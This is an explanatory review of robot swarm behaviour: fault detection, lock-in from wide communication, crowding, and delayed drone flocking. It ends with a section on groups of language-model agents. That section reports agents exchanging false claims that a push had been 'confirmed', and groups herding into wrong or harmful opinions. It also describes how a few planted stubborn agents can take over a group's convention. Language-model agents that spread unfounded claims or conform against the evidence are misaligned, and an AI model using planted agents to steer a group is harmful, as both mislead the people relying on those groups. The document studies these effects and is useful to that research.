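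Many demonstrations of robustness still involve robots that stop taking part completely when they fail. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) reports that real and simulated swarms reorganised themselves after up to two-thirds of their robots had failed permanently. When an aerial robot failed, it landed at once. In the fault tests of *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), failed robots likewise stopped contributing to the swarm's movement and work, and the rest kept to their main formations and tasks. These results are useful, but they offer little evidence about the effect of a robot that has stopped moving and still attracts its neighbours.

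### Recognising a stuck robot

Both of Winfield's papers recommended something like an immune system, in which healthy robots recognise a faulty neighbour and isolate it. The hard part is recognising the fault. In 2009 Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo proposed that robots flash lights in time with one another, as some fireflies do, and treat any robot that stops flashing as failed. This detects dead robots, but Shefi and colleagues point out that it is little use when a robot's motors fail and its light keeps flashing, which is the more dangerous case.

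Robots could instead watch whether their neighbours are moving. This is hard because a moving robot's camera picks up the robot's own motion as well as its neighbours'. Two robots driving side by side look stationary to each other, while a stuck robot seems to slide backwards. A robot cannot reliably subtract its own motion, because its wheels slip and other robots bump into it.

In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) solved this for robots that rely on cameras by having each robot stop briefly at irregular intervals, as young locusts do when they march. While a robot is paused, any movement it sees must come from others, and it marks neighbours that stay still as possibly faulty.

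Their equations also show why a stuck robot holds others so firmly. A robot at distance r from a neighbour feels a pull proportional to

(r − d) / r²

where d is the distance it prefers. A negative value pushes it away. With d at 10 centimetres, the pull is 1.4 units at 12 centimetres, 2.2 at 15 and 2.5 at 19, the farthest a robot can see. So the pull from a stuck robot keeps getting stronger as a healthy one moves away, right up to the point where it loses sight of the stuck robot.

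Once a robot has marked a neighbour as faulty, it can stop following that neighbour and only avoid hitting it. But a healthy robot that has paused also looks stuck. In tests without faults, each robot wrongly suspected between one and two neighbours on average. Robots that stopped following healthy neighbours could split the swarm into groups heading in different directions.

The remedy was to give each suspect a 50 per cent chance of being treated as faulty at every step. On average this halves the suspect's pull but leaves its push at full strength, so robots still avoid collisions. Halving both the pull and the push did not work. Shefi and colleagues tested the random rule in simulated swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots, with none, 10 per cent or 20 per cent of them stuck, and ran each combination 50 times. The healthy robots lined up at least as well as in swarms that never paused, and the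 advantage grew with the number of stuck robots. Pausing made the swarm slower when few robots were faulty, but as more failed, the pausing swarm kept its speed while the ordinary one slowed sharply.

*Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) describes a different approach. Each robot records six yes-or-no facts about its own behaviour, and a neighbour estimates the same facts from outside. If a robot's controller is ordering it forward but the neighbour sees it standing still, the two records disagree. The neighbour then runs tests, such as having the robot turn on each wheel, to find the broken part. The swarm stores the pattern so that it can recognise the same fault faster next time.

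They tried this in simulation on the beacon task, with one to five faulty robots out of ten, and it greatly improved performance for most types of fault. Part of the gain came because a robot and its tester warned others away, which stopped the pair from anchoring the swarm. Robots that could see only ahead did not need repair. They were not drawn back towards companions behind them, so they kept going and sometimes brought the whole swarm to the beacon sooner. The repairs were imaginary, however, because no swarm robot could replace its own motors.

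Faults that come and go are harder to detect. A robot with a poor satellite signal may send wrong positions for a few seconds and then correct ones again. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which each robot sets up a backup route for messages before anything goes wrong. If the positions arriving by the main and backup routes disagree too much, the robot switches to the backup until the fault clears. With this method, formations of 20 robots got into position despite intermittent faults. The method assumes that the robots have a fault-free leader, so it gives up some of the independence that makes a swarm attractive.

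### Wear, repair and abandoned robots

In most of these tests, robots fail suddenly, but real motors and sensors often wear out or collect dust over time. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, adapted a model of the immune system to catch gradual decline. Every few seconds, a robot records a short sample of its speed, turning and power use. The sample's score rises if it resembles the robot's own recent behaviour and falls if it resembles that of its neighbours. If the score is high, the robot keeps doing something the others do not, and the program reports a fault. Samples that resemble known faults also score higher.

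In simulations with ten robots, the program initially flagged robots with worn motors for about 64 to 78 per cent of the time they were in poor condition. After learning from earlier detections, it flagged them for 79 to 86 per cent of that time, and it rarely flagged healthy robots. Its diagnoses of which motor was worn were correct 79 per cent of the time. Swarms that used the program to send worn robots for repair collected 70 to 97 per cent as many items as swarms given perfect information about each robot's condition.

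The method needs about five robots to establish what is normal, and most of them have to be working properly. False alarms increased once six or more of the ten robots were wearing out together, because worn behaviour had become the norm and a healthy robot could look abnormal.

Detecting a faulty robot is useful only if something can then be done about it. The simplest response is to switch it off, which stops a stuck robot from signalling and so ends the anchoring. However, O'Keeffe found that when robots keep failing and replacements keep arriving, the dead robots become obstacles. Working robots spend longer near them while steering round, so they are more likely to fail there too, and the pile grows. In narrow corridors, this positive feedback could block the way completely.

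The alternative is to send a robot back to base for repair while it can still drive. With the same fault detector, swarms that did this collected between 64 per cent more items and more than ten times as many as swarms that switched faulty robots off, except when there were five robots that depended on a chain of neighbours. But that comparison favours repair, because the detector raised the alarm early, which gave robots time to return but also meant that the other swarms switched off robots that could still work. When switching off was instead timed by an ideal detector that waited for the best moment, the two policies usually performed within a few per cent of each other, although repair also saves the robots for further use. Neither the detector nor an early return would have helped the e-pucks, because their motors failed all at once and they could not drive back.

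## When do more robots or more communication make a swarm perform worse?

A swarm can also perform badly when every robot works properly. If each robot receives messages from all the others, the swarm may stick to an old decision after a better option has appeared. Robots that share a small space waste time avoiding one another, and drones that react to outdated positions may swing back and forth, collide or lose contact. Engineers can reduce these problems, but usually by making the swarm slower, less accurate or less cohesive.

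### Fifty robots and a better site

A swarm monitoring a forest fire might agree on where firefighters are most needed, then have to choose another place when the wind turns. *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and colleagues, 2021) tested a small version of this problem with 50 Kilobots, simple robots about 3.5 centimetres across that move at a centimetre a second. The robots wandered around a one-metre square with up to three sites, each with a quality between 0 and 1. The sites were virtual, so an overhead camera system tracked the robots and sent each one a simulated sensor reading when it came within 20 centimetres of a site.

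Each robot remembers one site at a time. Twice a second, it broadcasts that site's location with a probability equal to the quality it measured. If equal numbers of robots remember a site of quality 0.8 and a site of quality 0.6, the better site gets four broadcasts for every three the other gets, on average. The robots never broadcast the quality, so other robots have to measure it themselves, with a typical error of 0.1.

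A robot can change its opinion in two ways:

1. Exploration: if it comes across a site that seems clearly better than its own, it may switch to that site.
2. Voting: every two seconds, it picks one of the messages it has received. If the message names a different site, the robot drops its opinion, stops broadcasting and goes to measure the other site. It keeps listening on the way and changes course if a later message names another site.

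Copying one randomly chosen neighbour is called the voter model. Making a robot fall silent when it receives a conflicting vote is a form of cross-inhibition, like the honeybee stop signal.

Talamali and colleagues found that a swarm of robots switched to a better site more reliably when each robot could hear only those nearby. At the start of each test, all the robots favoured a site of quality 0.6, and a site of quality 0.8 then appeared. A run succeeded if, on average, more than 80 per cent of the swarm favoured the new site in the last ten minutes. When robots could hear only others within 10 centimetres, the swarm succeeded in all six runs with real robots and all 100 simulated runs. When every robot could hear every other, it did not succeed reliably. In simpler simulations with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, swarms of more than ten robots that all heard one another never switched.

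### How a good discovery gets outvoted

Suppose one robot has found the new site and the other 49 still favour the old one. If every robot hears all the others, the finder receives votes only for the old site, so it goes back to favouring that site the next time it picks a message. Each of the others hears one vote for the new site and 48 for the old one. It picks the new site with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 48 × 0.6), or 2.7 per cent, so on average between one and two robots set off to inspect it. But a walk of 30 centimetres takes half a minute, during which a robot picks about 15 more messages, and nearly all of them send it back to the old site.

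With a communication range of 10 centimetres, a robot can reach only about 1.5 others on average, and about a fifth of the time it can reach none. The robot that found the new site can therefore keep broadcasting for longer, and a robot that it recruits receives fewer votes against the site.

Talamali and colleagues describe this with a mean-field model that they adapted to take account of the swarm's size and communication range. In its simplest version, robots switch sites directly, without inspecting them first. Let x be the share of the swarm that favours the new site, y the share that favours the old one, and S the number of robots. The sites have qualities q₁ and q₂. Then x changes at the rate

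dx/dt = d·q₁·y + [mSy / (1 + mSy)]·q₁·x − [mSx / (1 + mSx)]·q₂·y

The first term covers robots that discover the new site themselves, and d is the rate at which a robot comes across a site. The second covers robots the new site's supporters win over, and the third covers supporters the new site loses. The rate m at which two robots come within range grows with the area a message reaches.

Neither bracket can exceed 1. The first is already fairly large at short range, because supporters of the new site have plenty of robots to recruit. A longer range increases it little, because their messages then compete with many others. The second is small at short range, because robots in the majority seldom meet the few supporters of the new site, but it rises steeply when every supporter comes within range of the whole majority.

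Suppose that five robots in a swarm of 50 favour the new site, which has a quality of 0.9, while the old site has a quality of 0.8. With a communication range of 10 centimetres and the model's other standard settings, the new site's gains are 0.155 and its losses 0.098, so its support grows. If the range covers the whole arena, gains rise to 0.189 but losses rise to 0.574, so support falls. At that range, the new site would need about 22 of the 50 robots before its support could grow.

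This is lock-in, and it occurs even though the better site gets more votes per supporter. A standard mean-field model, which treats the swarm as infinitely large and omits the competition between messages, wrongly predicts that the better site always wins.

### When it helps to hear more

Wide communication suits tasks in which robots only have to pass on information, such as an alarm, and do not vote on it. When news of the better site spread in the simulations, it spread fastest among robots that could all hear one another, but in those swarms it usually died out before it could spread.

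A wide communication range also does less harm when the options have similar support. An earlier method made use of this by having robots explore without communicating before they exchanged votes, so that no site started with an overwhelming majority.

Cutting off communication works well only for robots with perfect sensors. A robot that measures sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8 with a typical error of 0.1 ranks them wrongly about 24 per cent of the time. In simulations with similar errors, robots that did not communicate could not agree on the best site, whereas short-range voting filtered out many of the mistakes. But very short ranges slowed the swarm, because robots rarely came close enough to exchange votes. The best range was therefore intermediate, and a designer has to find it for each swarm.

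Changing the voting rule involves similar compromises. Under a local majority rule, a robot adopts whichever site most of its neighbours favour. If three of its ten neighbours favour a new site, the robot has a 30 per cent chance of adopting it under the voter model but no chance under the majority rule. Majority voting produces agreement sooner, but Talamali and colleagues found that it too worked best with few links between robots. Another remedy, keeping some "stubborn" robots permanently committed to each inferior site, prevents any opinion from dying out. But these robots never join the consensus, and they need to know the sites in advance.

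Another approach is to make robots more cautious when they combine beliefs. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, 2026) represents a belief as a list of situations that an agent considers possible. If one agent's list is 1, 2 and 3 and another's is 2, 3 and 4, the usual rule keeps only 2 and 3. A less precise rule keeps all four when the lists are not similar enough. In simulations, some imprecision improved accuracy when the group started with a strong bias towards wrong beliefs. However, agents may stay undecided between several situations for longer. Other recent methods give the decision to only part of the swarm (*SubCDM*, 2025) or have robots detect changes in their environment (*Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments*, 2026).

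### Robots that get in the way

Robots can slow one another down without exchanging any messages. In *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, Lerman and Galstyan (2002) studied interference, the time robots lose because they compete for space. When robots only had to pick up objects, a larger group collected them faster, though each extra robot helped less than the one before. When they also had to carry the objects to a home area, adding robots beyond an optimal group size made the group perform worse.

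*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* explains the second task in detail. When two robots detect each other, each stops, turns through a random angle and moves off again, which takes about three seconds. Robots meet most often near home because they all have to go there, so the model doubles the rate of encounters for robots on their way home. A trip that would take 16 seconds without interference takes

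16 × (1 + 0.08 × 3 × N) seconds

in a group of N robots, where 0.08 is the rate of encounters per second with each robot. That makes 35 seconds with five robots and 54 with ten. The real delay grows faster still, because a robot that dodges one neighbour in a crowd often runs into another.

Simulations with one to ten robots and 20 objects agreed well with the model. Adding robots shortened the time the group took to finish up to a certain group size, then lengthened it. Output per robot fell with every addition, even while the group was getting faster.

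As a made-up example, suppose a robot could deliver one object a minute if nothing slowed it down, but each robot in the area, including itself, lowers its rate by 0.02 objects a minute. A group of N robots then delivers N(1 − 0.02N) objects a minute.

| Robots | Objects per robot per minute | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Output peaks at 25 robots, and 40 robots deliver no more than 10 robots do. A 26th robot would deliver 0.48 objects a minute but reduce the combined output of the other 25 by 0.5. An engineer who watched only the new robot would see it working steadily and might conclude that adding it had helped.

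The arena's layout matters as much as the number of robots. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts these results with work by Ken Sugawara and colleagues, who put the home area in the middle of the arena instead of at the edge. Doubling the number of robots halved the time, with no sign of a best group size. When robots that found an object signalled others to search nearby, doubling the number usually cut the time by more than half. More communication helped here because the robots were sharing where to find more objects and had no earlier decision to overturn.

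In experiments with real foraging robots, Rybski, Larson and colleagues found in *Communication strategies in Multi-Robot Search and Retrieval* that more complex communication did not necessarily shorten the task, but tended to make completion times vary less.

### An average can hide a traffic jam

The smooth rise and fall in the example is misleading near the best swarm size. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) found that a swarm close to that size may either work almost perfectly or hardly at all.

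One simulation modelled a clothing warehouse in which robots hang from rails and carry one bag each. At low traffic, deliveries rose in step with the number of robots entering. At about 10,000 robots an hour, a few of the 96 runs jammed and delivered very little. As traffic increased further, more runs jammed, until all of them did. Between these two levels, some runs still achieved the maximum while others delivered almost nothing. If half the runs deliver 100 bags and half deliver none, the average is 50, even though no run delivered 50 bags.

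The same split appeared in two smaller tasks. When simulated robots pushed objects together, about six robots gave the best results, and with ten or more the runs divided into successes and failures. In a task much like the e-pucks' journey to a beacon, swarms moved fastest with about 15 robots, but at that size some started to stall because their robots kept triggering one another's avoidance rule. This stalling differs from the anchoring that a partial failure causes, because no robot had failed.

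An engineer who chooses the number of robots that gives the best average performance may therefore leave the swarm on the verge of jamming. Kuckling and colleagues warn that such a swarm may run well for a long time before it suddenly breaks down. Using fewer robots than the apparent optimum lowers output somewhat but provides a margin of safety.

### Ways to relieve crowding

The simplest remedy is to send some of the robots elsewhere. In the made-up example, 40 robots in one area deliver 8 objects a minute, but 20 in each of two separate areas deliver 24 altogether. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, developed a method for dividing robots among several tasks according to how much each extra robot would add. For tasks that suffer from crowding, they used a formula from parallel computing, in which the performance of n robots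 is

n / [1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1)]

Here α measures competition for shared resources such as space, and β measures the effort of staying coordinated. As robots are added, performance levels off if β is zero but eventually falls if β is above zero. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.001, for example, performance peaks at about 31 robots.

Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to decide whether a floor was mostly black or mostly white. When the robots could pass through one another, larger groups were more accurate, up to a limit. When they blocked one another's movement, very large groups did worse, so crowding can make decisions less accurate as well as slow physical work. The method needs a central computer that has been given information in advance about how extra robots affect performance on each task, and it does not reassign robots once they have started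 a task.

Random movement can break up jams when robots share a space. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025) studied robots that each head for their own destination and stop if another robot is in front of them. Robots that always face straight towards their goals can block one another permanently. If they turn at random, one of them may find a gap. With too little randomness, the robots still end up in a large jam and reach almost no goals. Above a critical level of randomness, large jams no longer last, and the swarm reaches the most goals just above that level.

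Randomness in a robot's heading helps it avoid jams but lengthens its journey. If σ is the typical deviation from the direct heading, in radians, a path becomes about e^(σ²/2) times as long. A deviation of 0.75, or 43 degrees, adds 32 per cent, while one of 1.5 triples the distance. Larger swarms need more randomness to avoid jams, so each robot wastes more movement. Tests with wheeled robots showed the same general behaviour. A simple rule based only on local sensing performed well up to moderate densities and needed far less computation than a central planner.

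Another way to reduce clogging is for some robots to do less. In *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (2025), robots dug a tunnel in a confined space and learned from collisions when to "give up" and dig less often. This reduced clogging but left some robots idle part of the time. According to Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus, the group size at which extra robots start to reduce productivity depends on how the robots coordinate. Better coordination can therefore raise that size, and no single number of robots is right for a given space.

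### Flocks that react too late

Crowding is a more serious problem when robots have to travel together. In *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026), doubling a swarm from 50 robots to 100 in the same arena multiplied the number of contacts between robots by 87. The number of possible pairs only quadruples, so the extra pairs alone cannot explain the rise. The number of contacts also depended on the task, and was highest when robots gathered at a light, at about 37,000 in one run.

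Boids gives each simulated bird the current positions of its neighbours. A real drone has to measure its position and send it by radio, and the drone that receives it needs time to change speed. If a drone flies at 6 metres a second and its neighbour receives its position half a second late, the drone has already moved 3 metres.

For example, a drone might try to stay 10 metres behind another one flying at a steady speed, starting from a gap of 14 metres. In each step, it corrects the whole error it sees. With fresh information, it reaches the right distance in one step and stays there. If its information is two steps old, the drone still sees a gap of 14 metres after the first step, when the gap is already 10, and it keeps closing in. The gap shrinks to 6 and then 2 metres, stays at 2 for one step, and then grows to 6, 14, 22 and 26 metres as the drone falls back too far. The drone then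 closes in again, narrowing the gap to 22 and then 10 metres, and at the next step it crashes into the one in front.

The drone follows a sensible rule, but its corrections come too late. In a flock of more than two drones, each drone's swings also disturb the neighbours reacting to it, so an oscillation can spread.

Weaker corrections solve the problem. If the drone closes only a quarter of the error it sees, the gap goes from 14 to 13, 12, 11 and 10.25 metres, then stays within about 0.6 metres of the target. However, the correction now takes four steps instead of the one it took with fresh information. A drone that responds this gently also needs more room in case its neighbour brakes, so the flock has to fly more slowly or spread out.

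In 2018 Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 drones outdoors as a flock without central control. *A Time-efficient Prioritised Scheduling Algorithm to Optimise Initial Flock Formation of Drones* (2025) cites flights of this kind as evidence that flocking rules need to allow explicitly for communication delays, limits on how drones can move, and barriers. Doing so adds many settings that affect one another. The designers adjusted these with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. The search takes a lot of computation before the first flight, and a different type of drone may need different settings.

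*Decentralised, Self-Organising Drone Swarms using Coupled Oscillators* (2025) describes later flight tests in which up to five drones started in a cross shape and adjusted their positions according to pulses from one another. At first the outer four repeatedly moved towards the centre and back out, pushing the middle one around. Smoothing the signals over time reduced this movement, which suggests that noise was at least part of the cause. But smoothing relies on older readings, so too much of it brings back the problem of delay. The drones also kept their cross shape, whereas five ideal agents in a simulation would have formed a pentagon.

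A designer can also measure the delay and add it to the simulation. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) used recorded flights of a flock near Bordeaux to model the lag between a drone's commanded and actual positions. Drones can instead act on predictions of what their neighbours will do next. *FDA Flocking* (2026) uses predicted velocities, although these are likely to be least accurate when a neighbour turns suddenly.

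The drones in *SwarmNxt* (2026) planned 1.2 seconds ahead and kept a safety radius of 0.45 metres to allow for errors in following their planned paths. Six of them flew for about two hours in total without colliding, despite communication delays and the loss of 0.2 per cent of messages. They flew to assigned points around a circle, so the test supports this way of avoiding collisions but provides little evidence about whether a flock would stay together. Doubling the safety radius would quadruple the area each drone reserves.

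### Flocks that split

A flock may fail by breaking up even if it avoids every collision. The rules that hold it together work only between drones within range of each other. Suppose two halves of a flock pass an obstacle on opposite sides at 5 metres a second, with their headings 60 degrees apart. The distance between them grows by 5 metres every second, so with a range of 10 metres they lose contact within about two seconds. If messages arrive half a second late, neither half can react to the other's turn until a quarter of that time has passed. Once they lose contact, each half remains an orderly flock, but no rule brings the two back together.

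A flock can split up even without obstacles or delays. In 2006, Reza Olfati-Saber showed mathematically that agents following a version of Reynolds's three rules generally end up in separate groups unless they start in favourable positions. Giving every agent the same target to steer towards kept the flock together. But the swarm then depends on global information, which every agent must know, and if the target is wrong, the whole flock goes to the wrong place.

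Paying more attention to neighbours can also make a swarm perform worse. The simulated animals in *Flocking in complex environments* (2019) could attend to only a limited amount of information at once. When this limit was very tight, their neighbours took up nearly all of their attention, so they coordinated their movements better but missed signs of danger around them. The paper compares this effect to an echo chamber. Below a critical level of attention, the groups were worse at picking up new information about their environment than animals that ignored one another completely. The robots that all heard one another's votes had a similar problem, since the few that had found something better were outnumbered by the many that had not.

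## Do groups of language-model agents behave like swarms?

Groups of language-model agents behave partly like swarms. They can agree on a choice without a controller, stick to it for no good reason and jam when they crowd together, much as ants and robots do. But each agent is far slower and more complicated than an ant. Groups can also develop preferences that do not appear when researchers test one new agent alone.

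Some systems called swarms have a controller. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) define an "Agent Swarm" as a hierarchy in which one model, the orchestrator, splits up a task, creates other agents to do the parts and combines their results. They found that the ten models they tested as orchestrators were better at handing out work than at combining the results. Running more agents at once did not reliably save more time. When such a group fails, the cause may simply be a bad decision by the orchestrator.

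Groups without an orchestrator are closer to classical swarms such as ant colonies and Boids, but they still differ from them.

| | Classical swarm | Language-model agents without an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralisation | No controller | No controller, though one company may supply the model behind every agent |
| Simplicity | A few rules that anyone can read | A written instruction plus whatever the model learned in training |
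| Locality | Short-range senses or a fixed radius | Whatever text the designer lets each agent see |
| Emergence | Group patterns that follow from the rules | Group patterns too, but the instruction may already describe them |
| Scale | Thousands of agents at little cost | Often about a second of computing for each decision |

Locality is the easiest of these to lose, because a program can pass any message to any agent. Agents that run the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers.

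### Boids and ants rebuilt from prompts

In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) rebuilt Boids and ant colony optimisation with language models. They used Swarm, OpenAI's experimental framework for building groups of agents.

In the Boids version, each boid sent the model three prompts at every step, one for each rule. Each prompt gave the boid's position and velocity, listed the other boids and asked for a change of velocity. The program then combined the three answers. With three boids, five steps and 30 trials, this took 1,350 prompts.

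The language-model boids were worse than ordinary ones at staying together and keeping their distance, and their results varied more between trials. Rahman and colleagues attributed the variation to loose wording such as "move slightly". All 30 trials took 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long as the ordinary program's 3.5 seconds. At roughly 0.8 seconds per prompt, a flock of 100 boids would need almost four minutes for one step if the prompts were sent one after another. Sending them all at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

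Three boids are also too few to tell whether a language-model flock would hold together. Each boid has only two neighbours, so the flock has no interior and cannot split into two groups.

The language-model ants did better than the classical program over 18 rounds of choosing between a short and a long path. By the last phase, they chose the short path every time, while the classical program chose it 73 per cent of the time. However, the language model took about 160 times as long. The classical program could run for 500 rounds in almost the same time as 18, and by round 200 it was choosing the short path about 98 per cent of the time.

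The success of the language-model ants is also less impressive than it looks, because their prompt told them to explore at first and later to choose the path with the better ratio of pheromone to distance. It even told them to answer "short" or "long". With an earlier prompt that gave only basic facts about the two paths, such as their lengths and pheromone levels, the ants did not explore at all. The change from exploring to choosing the best path therefore came from the instructions and was not emergent in the strict sense.

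For practical use, Rahman and colleagues suggest hybrid systems. For example, a language model could set the strategy while classical rules handle fast tasks such as avoiding collisions.

### Five tasks on a grid

A second benchmark, SwarmBench, tests whether language models can coordinate when each sees only its immediate surroundings. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, placed agents on a grid where each could see a five-by-five square of cells. An agent could send short anonymous messages to others in view and had a record of its last five rounds. Each agent also knew its exact coordinates on the map, so its information was not wholly local. Thirteen models attempted five tasks, with five runs of each.

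| Task | What earns points | Best average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Surrounding a fast-moving prey on all four sides | 9.6 (o4-mini) | 0.6 |
| Synchronisation | Getting every agent's light on, then every light off, and so on | 12.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.2 |
| Foraging | Carrying food to a nest | 5.8 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0 |
| Flocking | Moving into a given shape | 9.4 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2.7 |
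| Transport | Pushing a heavy obstacle out of an exit and escaping quickly | 0.71 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0 |

No model was best at everything. In Transport, which needs at least five agents to push in the same direction, eleven of the thirteen models never scored. The spread of the results implies that the other two, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, each succeeded in only one of five runs.

Some of the failures resemble those of robot swarms. Agents crowded around food or the nest and blocked one another, and Foraging scores fell as the group grew. Widening each agent's view from three cells across to five generally improved scores, but widening it to seven brought little further gain and slightly lowered Transport scores.

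Other failures had more to do with language. In several tasks, the messages an agent received predicted its next action better than what it could see did, yet their content was only weakly related to the group's success. In one recorded round of Transport, the agents had lined up below the obstacle, where the rules allowed them only to push it upwards. Their messages were about pushing it left, which was impossible from there, and included a claim that five agents had confirmed the push. Another agent read these messages and moved up to join in.

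The thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models could do. Researchers have since trained agents specifically to coordinate. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow one local rule and used it for every agent in groups of 16, 32 and 64. The agents do not know how large the group is or who the others are. Their messages expire, much as pheromone evaporates, and agents cannot strengthen a message by passing it on.

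Zou and colleagues tested these agents on SwarmBench and on Silo-Bench, in which each agent holds a private piece of information and can exchange messages only through a few links. On Silo-Bench, groups of 64 agents succeeded 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for groups that used fixed rules or only temporary exchanges. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the expiring messages, but the design restores some of the negative feedback that plain conversation lacks.

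### A preference that no new agent has

The clearest case of emergent behaviour in these groups comes from a naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five games, and its prompt mentioned a single partner but not the wider group.

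Nothing in the game rewarded agreement across the whole group, but every group reached it. Groups using three of the four models tested did so by about the fifteenth population-wide round. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters won far more often than others. All the letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often, just as ants settled on either of two equal branches about half the time. Sometimes the group's bias matched that of its members. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individuals strongly preferred A, and so did the group. But groups also favoured certain letters when individual agents had no initial preference.

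Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. A new agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from half. After one game, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and changed one that had not, but its overall chance of choosing M was still about even, at 48.7 per cent. After two games, the chance rose to 56.3 per cent.

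Almost four-fifths of this tilt comes from two histories in which an agent has failed twice. An agent that played Q against M, then switched and played M against Q, chooses M next 55 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history, M against Q and then Q against M, would choose M 45 per cent of the time if it treated the letters alike, but it does so 85 per cent of the time. Positive feedback then strengthens the tilt, because as M becomes more common, more agents succeed with it and keep it.

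The tilt is a property of each agent, so a researcher could in principle find it without running a group. But it appears only after certain histories, so a test that starts every agent with an empty memory would miss it. There are also many histories to check, since an agent that remembers five games has 1,024 possible full histories with two letters and ten billion with ten.

A group of agents can prefer the letter M without doing harm, but if purchasing agents came to favour one supplier in the same way, their agreement would give a false impression of that supplier's quality.

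### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it usually kept to it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The rest of the group switched to that letter if there were enough of these committed agents, but the group remained mixed if there were too few.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a letter varied widely. In groups running Llama 3, 2 per cent was enough in one case, which is a single agent in a group of 48. Groups running Llama 2 needed up to 67 per cent, a majority. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Letters that groups already tended to favour were harder to overturn.

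The Llama 3 agents were in larger groups and remembered only three games instead of five, so the comparison between models is not quite even. A shorter memory probably makes agents easier to convert, because fewer contrary games are enough to replace everything they remember.

In robot swarms, a few stubborn members can be useful because they keep a neglected option under consideration. The naming game shows that stubborn members can also be used to attack a group. An outsider who controlled one agent in 48 could sometimes change what the whole group did, and testing one model would not show how vulnerable a group running a different model was.

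### Conformity in larger groups

The naming game rewards agents for copying others, but copying is riskier when there is a correct answer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) looks at groups in which each agent's recommendation becomes part of what later agents see, so an early mistake can spread to everyone.

Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time and can see every earlier answer. If the first two agents agree, the third has good reason to follow them even if its own evidence points the other way. The fourth agent learns nothing new from the third's answer, so it follows too. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The group settles on the wrong answer about 16 per cent of the time, however many agents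 there are. If 101 agents answered separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 50,000 questions.

Language models follow others somewhat less mechanically than this. In earlier experiments summarised in the same paper, all eleven models tested conformed to some extent, but larger ones were more independent. Models conformed more when their peers were numerous, unanimous and confident in tone.

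*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how much support a model needs before it resists a wrong answer from seven peers. In the table, allies are peers that do not back the wrong answer.

| Allies among the seven peers | Small models conforming | Medium models conforming | Large models conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
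| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

People often stop conforming once they have a single ally. The large models conformed less with each added ally, but the small and medium ones changed little until the wrong answer was close to losing its majority. This resembles the majority rule in robot swarms, where a few robots that have found a better option cannot get the rest to switch.

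Larger groups do not necessarily conform less. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 per cent of the agents privately opposed the policy they discussed, and conformity rates were between 55 and 65 per cent in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40. But the prompt told the opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and gave them a false impression of what others believed. This makes the experiment better evidence that group size makes little difference than that agents conform without such prompting.

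*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents running three different models. It describes them with the Curie–Weiss model, a mean-field model that physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the share of the group that holds one opinion minus the share that holds the other. In the model's standard form, an agent chooses the first opinion with probability

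P(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(βm + h)))

Here β is the pull of the majority and h is the agent's own leaning. As an invented example, suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.1 in favour of a harmless opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the harmless opinion 55 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group hold the harmful opinion, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses the harmless one only 10 per cent of the time. The result is lock-in, in which about 90 per cent of the group continue to hold the harmful opinion although every member leans slightly towards the harmless one.

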